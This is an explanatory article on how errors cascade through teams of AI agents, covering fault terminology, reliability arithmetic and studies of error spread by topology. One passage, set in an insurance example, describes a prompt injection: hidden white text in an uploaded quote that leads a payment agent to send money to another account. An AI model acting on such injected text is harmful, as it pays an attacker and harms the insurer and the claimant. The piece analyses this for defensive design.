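# Containing failures in systems of AI agents: error cascades, trust boundaries and tolerance of partial failure

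## What are cascades and trust boundaries in a system of AI agents?

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through software tools such as a browser or a database, and observing the result. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a fixed sequence of model calls, since it lets the agent change its approach when an action turns out badly. A multi-agent system links two or more agents, so that what one does can depend on what another has done. The link may be a message or a shared file, and passing a request, a result or a piece of evidence across it is called a handoff. Many such systems have an orchestrator, which is an agent or ordinary program that splits up a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results.

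Splitting work among agents lets each one specialise, but it also makes them depend on one another. A cascade is a failure that spreads because other agents rely on the output or service of the part that failed. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests should be checked because they are passing between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others, and it has a large effect on how far a failure travels. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a star, every message goes through an orchestrator at the hub. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the other agents generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor division of the work affects all of them. In a mesh, any agent may exchange messages with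 any other.

In mid-2026, companies still rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and the main exception they found was coding tools in which an orchestrator starts several worker agents on parts of a job. Some firms also ran narrow pipelines to handle customers' documents or queries, often with only one agent active at a time.

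### An insurance claim as an example

Suppose an insurer settles household claims with an orchestrator and five agents.

| Agent | Task | What it is able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Turns the claimant's documents into a claim record | Open uploaded files, write to the record |
| Coverage agent | Checks whether the policy covers the event | Look up policies |
| Estimating agent | Works out the loss | Read the record, run calculations |
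| Decision agent | Approves or refuses the claim, or refers it to staff | Change the claim's status |
| Payment agent | Pays the claimant | Order bank transfers |

Every agent reports to the orchestrator, so the messages form a star, but the dependencies form a chain in which the payment depends on the decision, the decision on the estimate, and the estimate on the record.

A storm damages a roof and the claimant uploads a roofer's quote for $8,400. The reading agent mistakes a smudge for an extra zero and records $84,000. The coverage agent correctly finds that the policy covers storm damage up to $250,000. The estimating agent subtracts the $1,000 deductible. The decision agent sees valid cover and an estimate well under the limit, and approves the claim. The payment agent transfers $83,000 instead of $7,400. Four of the five agents did their jobs properly with the information they had.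 Reid and colleagues give a similar case from a supply chain, in which a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K" and a purchasing agent places rush orders for ten times the material.

On another day the policy database goes down. The coverage agent returns nothing, the orchestrator waits and tries again, and new claims pile up behind the first. The records contain no false information, but no claims get paid. The outage becomes more dangerous if the orchestrator is set to move on after three failed attempts. The decision agent then receives a file with no coverage check and may treat the lack of an objection as a pass.

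### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers named these events long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

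In the claims system, the reading agent's weakness with smudged digits is a fault, which stays dormant while the scans are clean. The $84,000 figure in the record is an error. The system as a whole fails only when the transfer goes out, and until then anyone who compares the record with the scan can correct the error.

The same three terms also apply inside the system. The reading agent has already failed when it hands over its record. Its failure is an external fault for the estimating agent, where it produces a new error. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation between components this way, and their account of a cascade is as exact as any in the newer literature.

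Faults also differ in what reaches the receiving part. In an omission fault, a message or result is lost or arrives too late, as when the policy database went down. In a content fault, the message arrives and can be read but is false, incomplete or out of date. In a Byzantine fault, a part may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different parts. An agent that reports $8,400 to the estimating agent and $84,000 to the payment agent has a Byzantine fault, and the two recipients can discover it only by comparing the figures they received.

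Omission faults are usually the easier ones to notice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs of agent teams, in most of which they lost, delayed or altered a message on purpose. Where a handoff of evidence vanished or missed its deadline and the task then failed, the failure always gave an immediate signal, at least in the runs with complete records. Where the handoff arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures were silent: work continued with no error signal and the task failed later. In one such run a checking agent accepted a message from which the researchers had removed three required pieces of evidence. The final answer happened to be right, and the run counted as a failure because the evidence for it was gone, so the figure reflects a stricter standard than a wrong answer. (The older literature uses "silent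 failure" for nearly the opposite case, a part that stops sending anything.)

Messages also get lost or damaged in ordinary distributed software, but its protocols deal with many of these failures. Checksums detect damaged data, timers detect missing replies, and fixed formats let a receiver reject malformed messages. A language model's wrong reply often passes all of these checks. It arrives on time and in the right format, and it sounds as confident as a correct one. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass named fields instead of free text, and give the example of a claims record with a field for the amount. That would catch an empty field but not a wrong amount such as 84000, because it is still a valid number.

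*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but in an agent an intact item can still be wrong. Designers also can't count on the receiving agent to notice the error. In one set of tests the paper cites, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

### Why partial failure is harder than a full stop

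If the whole claims system stops working, no money is paid out and the staff know that they must take over. Designers often aim for this kind of complete stop in single components, and call a component fail-stop if halting is, to an acceptable extent, the only way it fails. In a partial failure, some functions stop or go wrong while the rest keep working. The parts still running then have to act without information about which of the others are reliable.

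When the payment agent orders a transfer and gets no confirmation, it can't tell whether the order never reached the bank, the bank is slow, or the bank has paid and only the reply was lost. Trying again is right if the order was lost, but it pays the claimant twice if only the reply was lost. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

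Conventional programs attach a fixed identifier to each request so that the bank can discard a repeat. A language model rewrites its request each time, so an identifier derived from the first version may not match the second. Restoring the agents to an earlier saved state does not reverse a payment that has already been sent.

An outage can even look like a result. Wang and colleagues studied a public collection of failed runs, including 58 from a system with an orchestrator and four other agents. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This turned an omission fault into a content fault, and the people who had labelled the collection wrongly blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs.

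### Trust, authority and injected instructions

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". By their measure, the less one part does to survive another part's failures, the more it trusts that part, even if nobody decided to trust it. The estimating agent trusts the reading agent completely in this sense, since it works from the record and never opens the scan.

A trust boundary belongs wherever the justified degree of trust changes. In the claims system, the most obvious one lies between the claimant's uploads and the reading agent, because a claimant can put anything into an upload. Another lies in front of the payment agent, because the text that agent receives can trigger a payment.

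An agent's authority is the set of actions it is technically able to carry out, regardless of its instructions. If the reading agent's login also opens the bank interface, the agent has authority to pay claims, even if its instructions forbid it. An agent's blast radius is everything it can affect if it fails or an attacker hijacks it. This can extend much further than its authority. The reading agent in the example cannot move money, but its misreading cost the insurer $75,600.

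Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose the roofer's quote contains a line in white type on a white page, invisible to a person, stating that the claim has passed review and that the money should go to a different account. The reading agent copies the line into the record, and the payment agent receives it as part of an internal file and acts on it. Such text crosses what Wang and colleagues describe as the boundary between data, which informs a decision, and authority, which permits an effect. Security engineers call the payment agent in this case a confused deputy, meaning a component with legitimate authority that has been tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

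The white text follows the same route as the smudged zero, but an attacker chooses the content and can keep trying until something gets through.

### The reliability sum and what it leaves out

The usual estimate of how often a chain of agents goes wrong is a multiplication. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, if all five must be right, and if errors at different steps are independent, then the chance of a clean run is

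0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Suppose five agents handle a claim in sequence, and each has a 95% chance of introducing no error. If errors are independent and never corrected, about 226 claims in 1,000 would contain at least one error, although each agent seems reliable by itself. With ten such steps, the chance of an error-free run is about 60%. Even at 99% per step, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

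Independence is a strong assumption. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that without it, five steps that are each 95% accurate have an overall accuracy between 75% and 95%, as long as no later step repairs an error. Accuracy is 75% if each agent spoils a different 5% of the claims, and 95% if all five fail on the same 5%, perhaps because they share a model that handles poor scans badly. Correlated failures therefore raise overall accuracy in a plain chain, but they do harm where one agent is meant to catch another's mistakes.

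Multiplying the success rates of separate steps overestimates agents' success on long tasks in some tests and underestimates it in others. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models, each working as a single agent, chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated business software. Success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model passed. That was 33 percentage points above the product of the subtasks' separate success rates. Some of the gap probably comes from the test's design, because links between subtasks are sparse and the grading covers only the earlier subtasks that the result depends on, while the multiplication counts all 20.

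*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite, a decline steeper than independent errors would produce, and attributes it to positive correlation between errors at different steps. Correlation alone seems unable to cause this, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, however the errors are related. A much steeper decline requires the error rate per step to rise as the task gets longer.

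The sum also leaves out repair. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds a check after each step. Let *p* be the chance that the step is right, *c* the share of errors that the check catches, and *r* the share of caught errors that it fixes. Let *f* be the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those false alarms that end with correct work being spoiled. The reliability of the step becomes

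*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*,

and the check is worth having only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*. To take some invented rates, let the check catch 60% of errors and fix 80% of those, while it flags 5% of correct steps and spoils 30% of what it flags. Five steps at 95% then give about 81% instead of 77%. If it flags 10% of correct steps, the result is about 76%, and the insurer would do better with no check at all. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a little damage to good work goes a long way.

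Later agents can also make an error worse, which the multiplication does not account for. It counts a misspelt street name and a roof at ten times its price as one error each. Wang and colleagues include both repair and worsening in an illustrative model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about six in ten survive. Halving the 3% chance of picking up an error, without adding repair, would raise survival only to about three in ten.

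## How does one agent's error spread to the others?

### From a stated claim to an agreed one

A false claim can gain support as agents build on it. Suppose four agents work as a software team's product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer, and each reads the earlier agents' work. The product manager reads an out-of-date notice that the company's sales data has moved to a new server, and states this in the requirements. The architect plans a program that loads its data from the new server, and the plan does not mention the notice. The engineer writes the code and tests, both with the wrong address. The reviewer compares the code with the plan and the plan with the requirements, finds that they match, and approves the program.

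Several documents now support the claim, but all of them are based on the same notice. No agent argued for it or voted on it. It counts as agreed because the later work is consistent with it, and correcting it would mean rewriting the requirements, the plan, the code and the tests.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model this process mathematically, following one false claim at a time. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim, implies it, or depends on it being true. The engineer's code is an example of the last case. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count. They call it a false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

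### A model of the spread

The model gives each agent *i* a number *s*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that it holds the claim at round *t*. The transmission rate β is the chance that one agent holding the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in the next round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether through a second look, an outside check or simple forgetting. The update rule is

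*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads.

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that picks it up. The square brackets contain the chance that at least one source succeeds, which is one minus the chance that they all fail. If β is 0.37, one source that holds the claim gives an agent a 37% chance of adopting it. With two such sources the chance is 1 − 0.63² ≈ 60%, and with four it is 84%. Each source counts as an independent attempt, even if all four copied the claim from the same place.

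While few agents hold the claim, these chances roughly add up, and in the long run each round multiplies the spread by (1 − δ) + βρ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the communication network. A rare claim therefore grows if

βρ > δ.

The spectral radius, ρ, measures how fast the number of routes through a network grows as the routes get longer. Formally, it is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table that records which agents read which. If five agents all read one another, each can pass a message to four others, so the number of routes grows fourfold with each step and ρ is 4. In a star with one hub and four workers, the hub can pass a message to four workers, but each worker can pass it only to the hub. The number of routes therefore grows fourfold every two steps, an average of twofold per step, so ρ is 2.

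Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for a full mesh of five agents, which gives βρ = 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. The correction rate δ is a probability, so it cannot reach 1.48, and no amount of correction stops the early growth. Even at δ = 1, where every agent drops the claim one round after adopting it, each has already passed it to about 1.48 others. Under the full update rule, the claim then levels off with about 23% of the agents holding it at any one time. At the fitted δ of 0.025, the number of agents holding the claim grows about two and a half times per round at first, and nearly all of them end up holding it.

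Designers of such a team would do better to lower β. With perfect correction, growth stops once β falls below 0.25, but at the fitted correction rate, β would have to fall below about 0.006.

### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

The condition βρ > δ can never hold in a one-way chain. Nothing travels back, so a chain of five agents has no route longer than four steps, and ρ is 0. Xie and colleagues built their chain this way, linking each agent only to the next. According to the condition, no error should spread widely in it. Yet the fitted β was 0.92, and the claim reached 92% of the agents by the last round. Even if each agent speaks only once, a claim starting with the first agent has a 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% chance of reaching the fifth.

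The update rule handles this correctly and passes the claim down the chain. The shortcut derived from it fails because it describes whether a claim keeps multiplying as it circulates, and in a pipeline nothing has to circulate. The $84,000 roof only needed to reach the payment agent once. Adding even one reply channel to a chain raises ρ from 0 to at least 1, yet when Xie and colleagues added reply channels at random, the claim reached fewer agents, 82%. For a pipeline, the chance of getting through each handoff is a better guide than βρ.

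The fitted rates also come from a very artificial task. The researchers planted a random codeword, ran five agents for five rounds, repeated this 20 times for each topology, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. Because a random codeword can't be false, the agents had nothing to correct, so correction rates close to zero are unsurprising. The model's curves stay close to the observed ones, but each fit uses two adjustable rates to match four points on an average curve. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of deliberate attacks, it typically missed the observed share of infected agents by about 17 percentage points. In those logs, β was 0.22 for one star-shaped framework and 0.47 for another, so topology alone is not enough to predict it.

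Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. The model holds β and δ constant, although both may change with an agent's role, the task and the stage of the work. Their yes-or-no measure of adoption may also miss an agent that partly accepts a claim or relaxes a constraint because of it.

### Planted errors in six frameworks

In their main experiment on ordinary errors, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work, and counted how many agents later stated or relied on it. They tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams, each with three or four agents. In five of them (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent ended up with the error in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average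 of 89.2% of agents did. The error spread even though several of the teams included a reviewer. MetaGPT and LangChain both run as one-way chains, so the growth condition would have ruled out their results as well.

Standing instructions carry more weight than an ordinary mistake, though. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message, without making it look official. In almost every setting, the claim reached the final product in few or no runs. The exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. The figures of 100% are therefore a fair guide to what happens when a source that the agents treat as authoritative, such as a configuration file, is wrong, but a poor estimate of how often an ordinary mistake, such as a misread digit, spreads through a team.

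How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. LangGraph and CrewAI both arrange their agents in a star, and an error planted at the hub infected 100% of the system in each. An error planted at a worker infected only 9.7% of the system in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

In a star of four agents, the model predicts that a seed at the hub will drive early growth √3 ≈ 1.7 times as strongly as a seed at a worker, but the measured gaps were about tenfold and sixfold. One likely reason is that the model applies the same β in both directions, although a worker receives the hub's messages as orders, while the hub receives the worker's messages as reports, which it may summarise or leave out. If the percentages count all four agents, those for seeds at workers are below the 25% that a single infected worker would make up. Many of these seeds must then have failed to show up in the worker's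 own output, perhaps because the hub never called on that worker.

Xie and colleagues also corrected the error at different stages. A correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. These figures measure how much faulty work had piled up before the correction and would have to be redone. Xie and colleagues interpret the increase as a growing resistance to correction, which they call consensus inertia, but the figures don't quite show that, because they would rise in the same way if every correction succeeded.

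### Errors that nobody planted

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks to study how agent teams fail when left alone. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the runs and identified 14 types of failure, which form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. On a held-out set, its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, but it missed almost a quarter of the failures they had marked.

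| Category | Ways to fail, with their share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), departing from the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
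| Verification (24%) | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Much of this list has little to do with false claims passing between agents. A team that repeats a step forever, or doesn't notice that it has finished, can fail without any agent accepting a false claim. Cascades like those Xie and colleagues modelled would mostly appear under verification. In one of the MAST runs, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed review because it compiled, although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

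MAST labels what went wrong in a run but does not trace how each error spread. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) traces this in 1,828 runs, 1,048 of them from the MAST collection. It uses a language model to find local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. Such errors occurred in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that the work behind it was free of errors.

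Of the 3,044 errors in the study, agents carried 17.6% forward without repair, and about 37% were trivial or had no traceable effect. In another 35% of cases, the agent that had made the error corrected it or found a way around it. The orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and a fellow agent repaired only 1.4%. Most repairs thus came from the agent that had made the error, which gives little support to the hope that other agents will catch what one misses. The study excluded errors that decided the outcome, so the 17.6% leaves out the worst cases. More than a third of the runs came from a single web-browsing system, so the shares may differ in other systems.

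Even these supposedly minor errors had consequences. Huang and colleagues took failed runs, replaced a faulty step and let the agents continue from there. With MetaGPT on general-knowledge questions, 47% of the failed runs then succeeded, compared with 1% when the researchers resumed them unchanged. Replacing the step raised the success rate by at least 23 percentage points in four of the seven set-ups and brought no clear gain in the other three. A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections, so part of the gain may come from its help rather than from removing the error.

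In teams that discuss a question over several rounds, the agents' reaction to one another seems to matter more than the first mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed discussions with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature agreement occurred in 20% of the successful discussions and 71% of the failed ones. It became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers, while reasoning errors became rarer. From their figures, a majority that started out wrong stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time, and a majority that started out right stayed right about nine times in ten. (Some of their other contrasts are less informative. Failed discussions showed far more "recovery failures", but a discussion that ends on a wrong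 answer has failed to recover almost by definition.)

Errors can also shrink as they pass from one model to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models write in turn about subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and everything the earlier models had written. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. When the researchers followed individual claims from one model to the next, they found that 35.2% were corrected and 19.4% weakened, while 21.3% were errors that survived and 7.3% were errors that got worse. In another 15.2% of cases, the next model deleted the claim or made a correct one wrong. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the chain lost some correct content along with the errors.

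The order of the models accounts for part of this improvement. The published averages match only if GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B, which had the best, always wrote third. But in a separate comparison of all six orders, GPT-5.3 did better when it wrote last (0.326 and 0.338) than when it wrote first (about 0.42), so seeing earlier drafts seems to have helped it.

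The agents' tasks may help explain why this result differs from the one with planted errors. In the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, every model saw the original question and rewrote the whole answer, so it could freely replace a bad claim. The estimating agent in the claims system only calculates from the record. An error is more likely to survive among agents that build on one another's work than among agents that revise it.

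Most of this evidence comes from models that were old by the end of 2026. The MAST runs used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, none of them newer than February 2025. Huang and colleagues reused many of the same runs. Pitre and colleagues worked with open-weight models, some of them very small, and Jamshidi and colleagues combined the much newer GPT-5.3 with two models from 2024.

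Better models seem to fail in fewer ways per run. When Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that diagnose computer outages, they found an average of 2.6 kinds of failure in runs with Gemini 3 Flash. They found 5.3 in runs with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, where a small reasoning error often led to further failures. But a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also pass on more errors. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%.

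## Does the arrangement of the agents limit the damage?

Three experiments seem to support different arrangements. Zhou and colleagues found that when messages between agents failed, a "flat" team still succeeded in 53.0% of runs, while a "hierarchical" team succeeded in only 3.2%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found the opposite. With one faulty agent, hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance and flat teams lost 10.5%. (The lead author is not the Huang behind *MASIF*.) Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, reported that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central orchestrator.

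Much of the disagreement comes from how the arrangements are named. In the sequential team of Zhou and colleagues, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision. Their flat team adds one link to this chain, which takes the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. Their hierarchical team has a supervisor and a single worker, so all the evidence comes back by one route.

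In the other study, "flat" means that agents exchange messages as equals, and "hierarchical" means that a judge or critic oversees several agents working on the same problem. The judge therefore sees more than one answer, while the supervisor with one worker sees only one. In both successful designs, the agent making the final decision has more than one source of information.

### Losing evidence on the way

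Zhou and colleagues used 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. They ran each task with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and interfered with messages at three points: the request that gives the worker its task, the observation returned by a tool, and the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults took effect, and 80.2% of the runs they affected failed. The sequential team succeeded in 3.3% of its faulted runs, almost the same as the hierarchical team.

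The flat team's large advantage came almost entirely from faults at the evidence handoff. When that message vanished, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's, and when its content was corrupted, 42.3 points higher. For faults at the two earlier points, the difference was below 0.7 points. This is expected from the design, since the extra link branches off after the worker has produced its evidence and before the researchers interfere with the message, so it always carries an intact copy. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment occurred at the evidence handoff, so the figure of 53.0% depends heavily on the choice of faults. A system that mostly loses requests would gain almost nothing from the extra link.

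The website administration tasks show the pattern most clearly. These are the success rates with DeepSeek when one message went missing, counting only tasks that succeeded without a fault:

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation from a tool | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Handoff of evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

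The middle row shows that a team with a single route can also recover if it gets another chance to see the evidence. In these tasks the worker calls its tools repeatedly, and 82 of the 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost an observation later received another table of data from the website. Of those 82 runs, 74 succeeded. The 28 runs that received no further table all failed. In the forum, software and office tasks, the agents never tried to retrieve the evidence again, and every run that lost a request or an observation failed, whatever the design.

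A second copy was much less useful when the first one arrived incomplete. The flat team then failed in 97.7% of the forum runs and in all the software and office runs, even though the intact copy was available. The strict grading described earlier may partly explain this. But the receiver can also mistake an incomplete message for a complete one, whereas a missing message gives it a reason to use the other copy.

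The arrangement of the agents affects the kind of failure that remains. Of all failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, and most of these came from partial content. In a matched set of runs with complete records, the flat team failed 32.1% of the time and the other two designs about 95%. But silent failures were almost as common in the flat team (16.6% of runs) as in the sequential one (17.6%), and they made up 51.6% of the flat team's failures.

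### Protections need an intact source

In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection. The first resent missing messages and discarded duplicates. The second checked whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if it was not. The first raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, but helped little when the evidence was bad. The second raised success from 55.6% to 100% when the evidence was partial, and from 50.0% to 100% when it had the wrong identity attached. Of 106 failures without protection, the first kind repaired 67.9% and the second repaired only the other 32.1%.

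Results were less perfect on a set of forum tasks, where the evidence check raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% for partial content and from 33.3% to 77.8% for corrupted content. This matched the team's success rate with no faults. In another test, the flat team finished every faulted run correctly without protection, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence along the way. The check removed these errors. Fetching evidence again only when the check failed, instead of every time, kept the overhead fairly low, saving two web requests per fault-free run, or 13% to 15% of the total.

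The protections stopped working once the fault reached every source. When only the first handoff was corrupted, the sequential team succeeded in none of 18 runs without protection and in all 18 with it. When the same corruption also hit the replacement, the team still succeeded in none. The flat team succeeded in all 18 runs in both cases because its extra link was still clean, but it succeeded in none when that link was corrupted too.

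The extra link also protects only what the worker produced. In the insurance example, a second copy of the claim record, sent directly to the decision agent, would help if the first got lost, but not if the roof quote was misread, because both copies would contain the wrong figure, $84,000. To catch that error, the decision agent would need the scan itself or a new reading of it.

### What the seventeenfold figure measures

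Kim and colleagues tested five designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to the generation of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. In the independent design, several agents work without exchanging messages, and a final step combines their results. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised design, the agents are connected in a mesh and debate with each other. The hybrid design has a central orchestrator and some direct links between workers. All designs had the same limit on the total amount of reasoning text.

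| Design | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent | Error factor in the run records | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The third column is calculated from the success rates, and the fourth gives the well-known figures for error amplification. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, describe error amplification as "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result". InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that independent agents can amplify errors up to about 17 times. This cannot mean that such teams give wrong answers 17 times as often as single agents, because single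 agents already failed at 53.4% of the tasks.

The factor of 17.2 comes from an analysis of the text that agents produce during a run. The paper also compares how often teams and single agents fail whole tasks, and that factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and the other team designs failed about as often as single agents. Describing the 17.2 as errors cascading from agent to agent is also misleading, because the independent agents never communicate. Their mistakes can combine only in the last step, which merges the results without checking them.

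Even as a measure of what happens inside a run, the amplification factor is a weak predictor of the outcome. Kim and colleagues assigned each design a single value for the factor and used it, along with other measurements, to predict success. The factor had no significant effect by itself (*p* = 0.66), although high amplification was associated with somewhat worse results on tasks where a single agent was already strong. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results of independent teams mainly to inefficiency.

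The kinds of error the agents made are better evidence for central checking. Independent agents left out something already established, such as a fact or constraint, in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for debating agents and 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Across the designs with some form of checking, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% compared with a single agent, while in independent teams they rose by 4.6%. Debating agents achieved part of this improvement without an orchestrator, and their average success rate was slightly higher than that of teams with one.

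Whether any of this improved the final result depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately, an orchestrated team did 80.8% better than a single agent. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step changes the conditions for the next, the same design did about 50% worse than a single agent. It also did 19.2% worse on command-line tasks. An orchestrator that catches errors can still lower the success rate if the work should not have been divided.

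### The agent at the top

Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems, two for each of their three structures, with one faulty agent in each. In some tests, they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but made errors that were hard to notice. In others, they intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. Averaged over coding, mathematics, translation and judging the quality of text, performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both much less capable than the models of late 2026.

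Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the top agent sees several versions of the answer and can drop a bad one. In one of the hierarchical systems, for example, two agents debate and a third judges them. A planted error sometimes improved the result. In some cases, another agent noticed the error and asked for a correction, which also fixed an older mistake. In others, the error seems to have interrupted a debate in which the agents kept repeating themselves.

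The comparison covers only two systems per structure, so it is hard to separate the effect of the structure from the systems' other differences. One of the linear systems and one of the flat ones ran only the coding tasks, where faulty agents did the most harm, and this may have widened the gap.

In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, the faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was always a debater or solver below the top, so the experiment did not test what happens when the judge is wrong. In a smaller coding test, they moved the fault to the agent that assigns the work. The success rate in MetaGPT, a linear system, was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. In Camel, where one agent instructs another, it was 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. Each gap amounts to only seven or eight of the 164 problems, so this is weak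 evidence that faults in the agent assigning the work do more damage. But it agrees with the much larger gap that Xie and colleagues found in star-shaped teams, where an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at a worker reached few.

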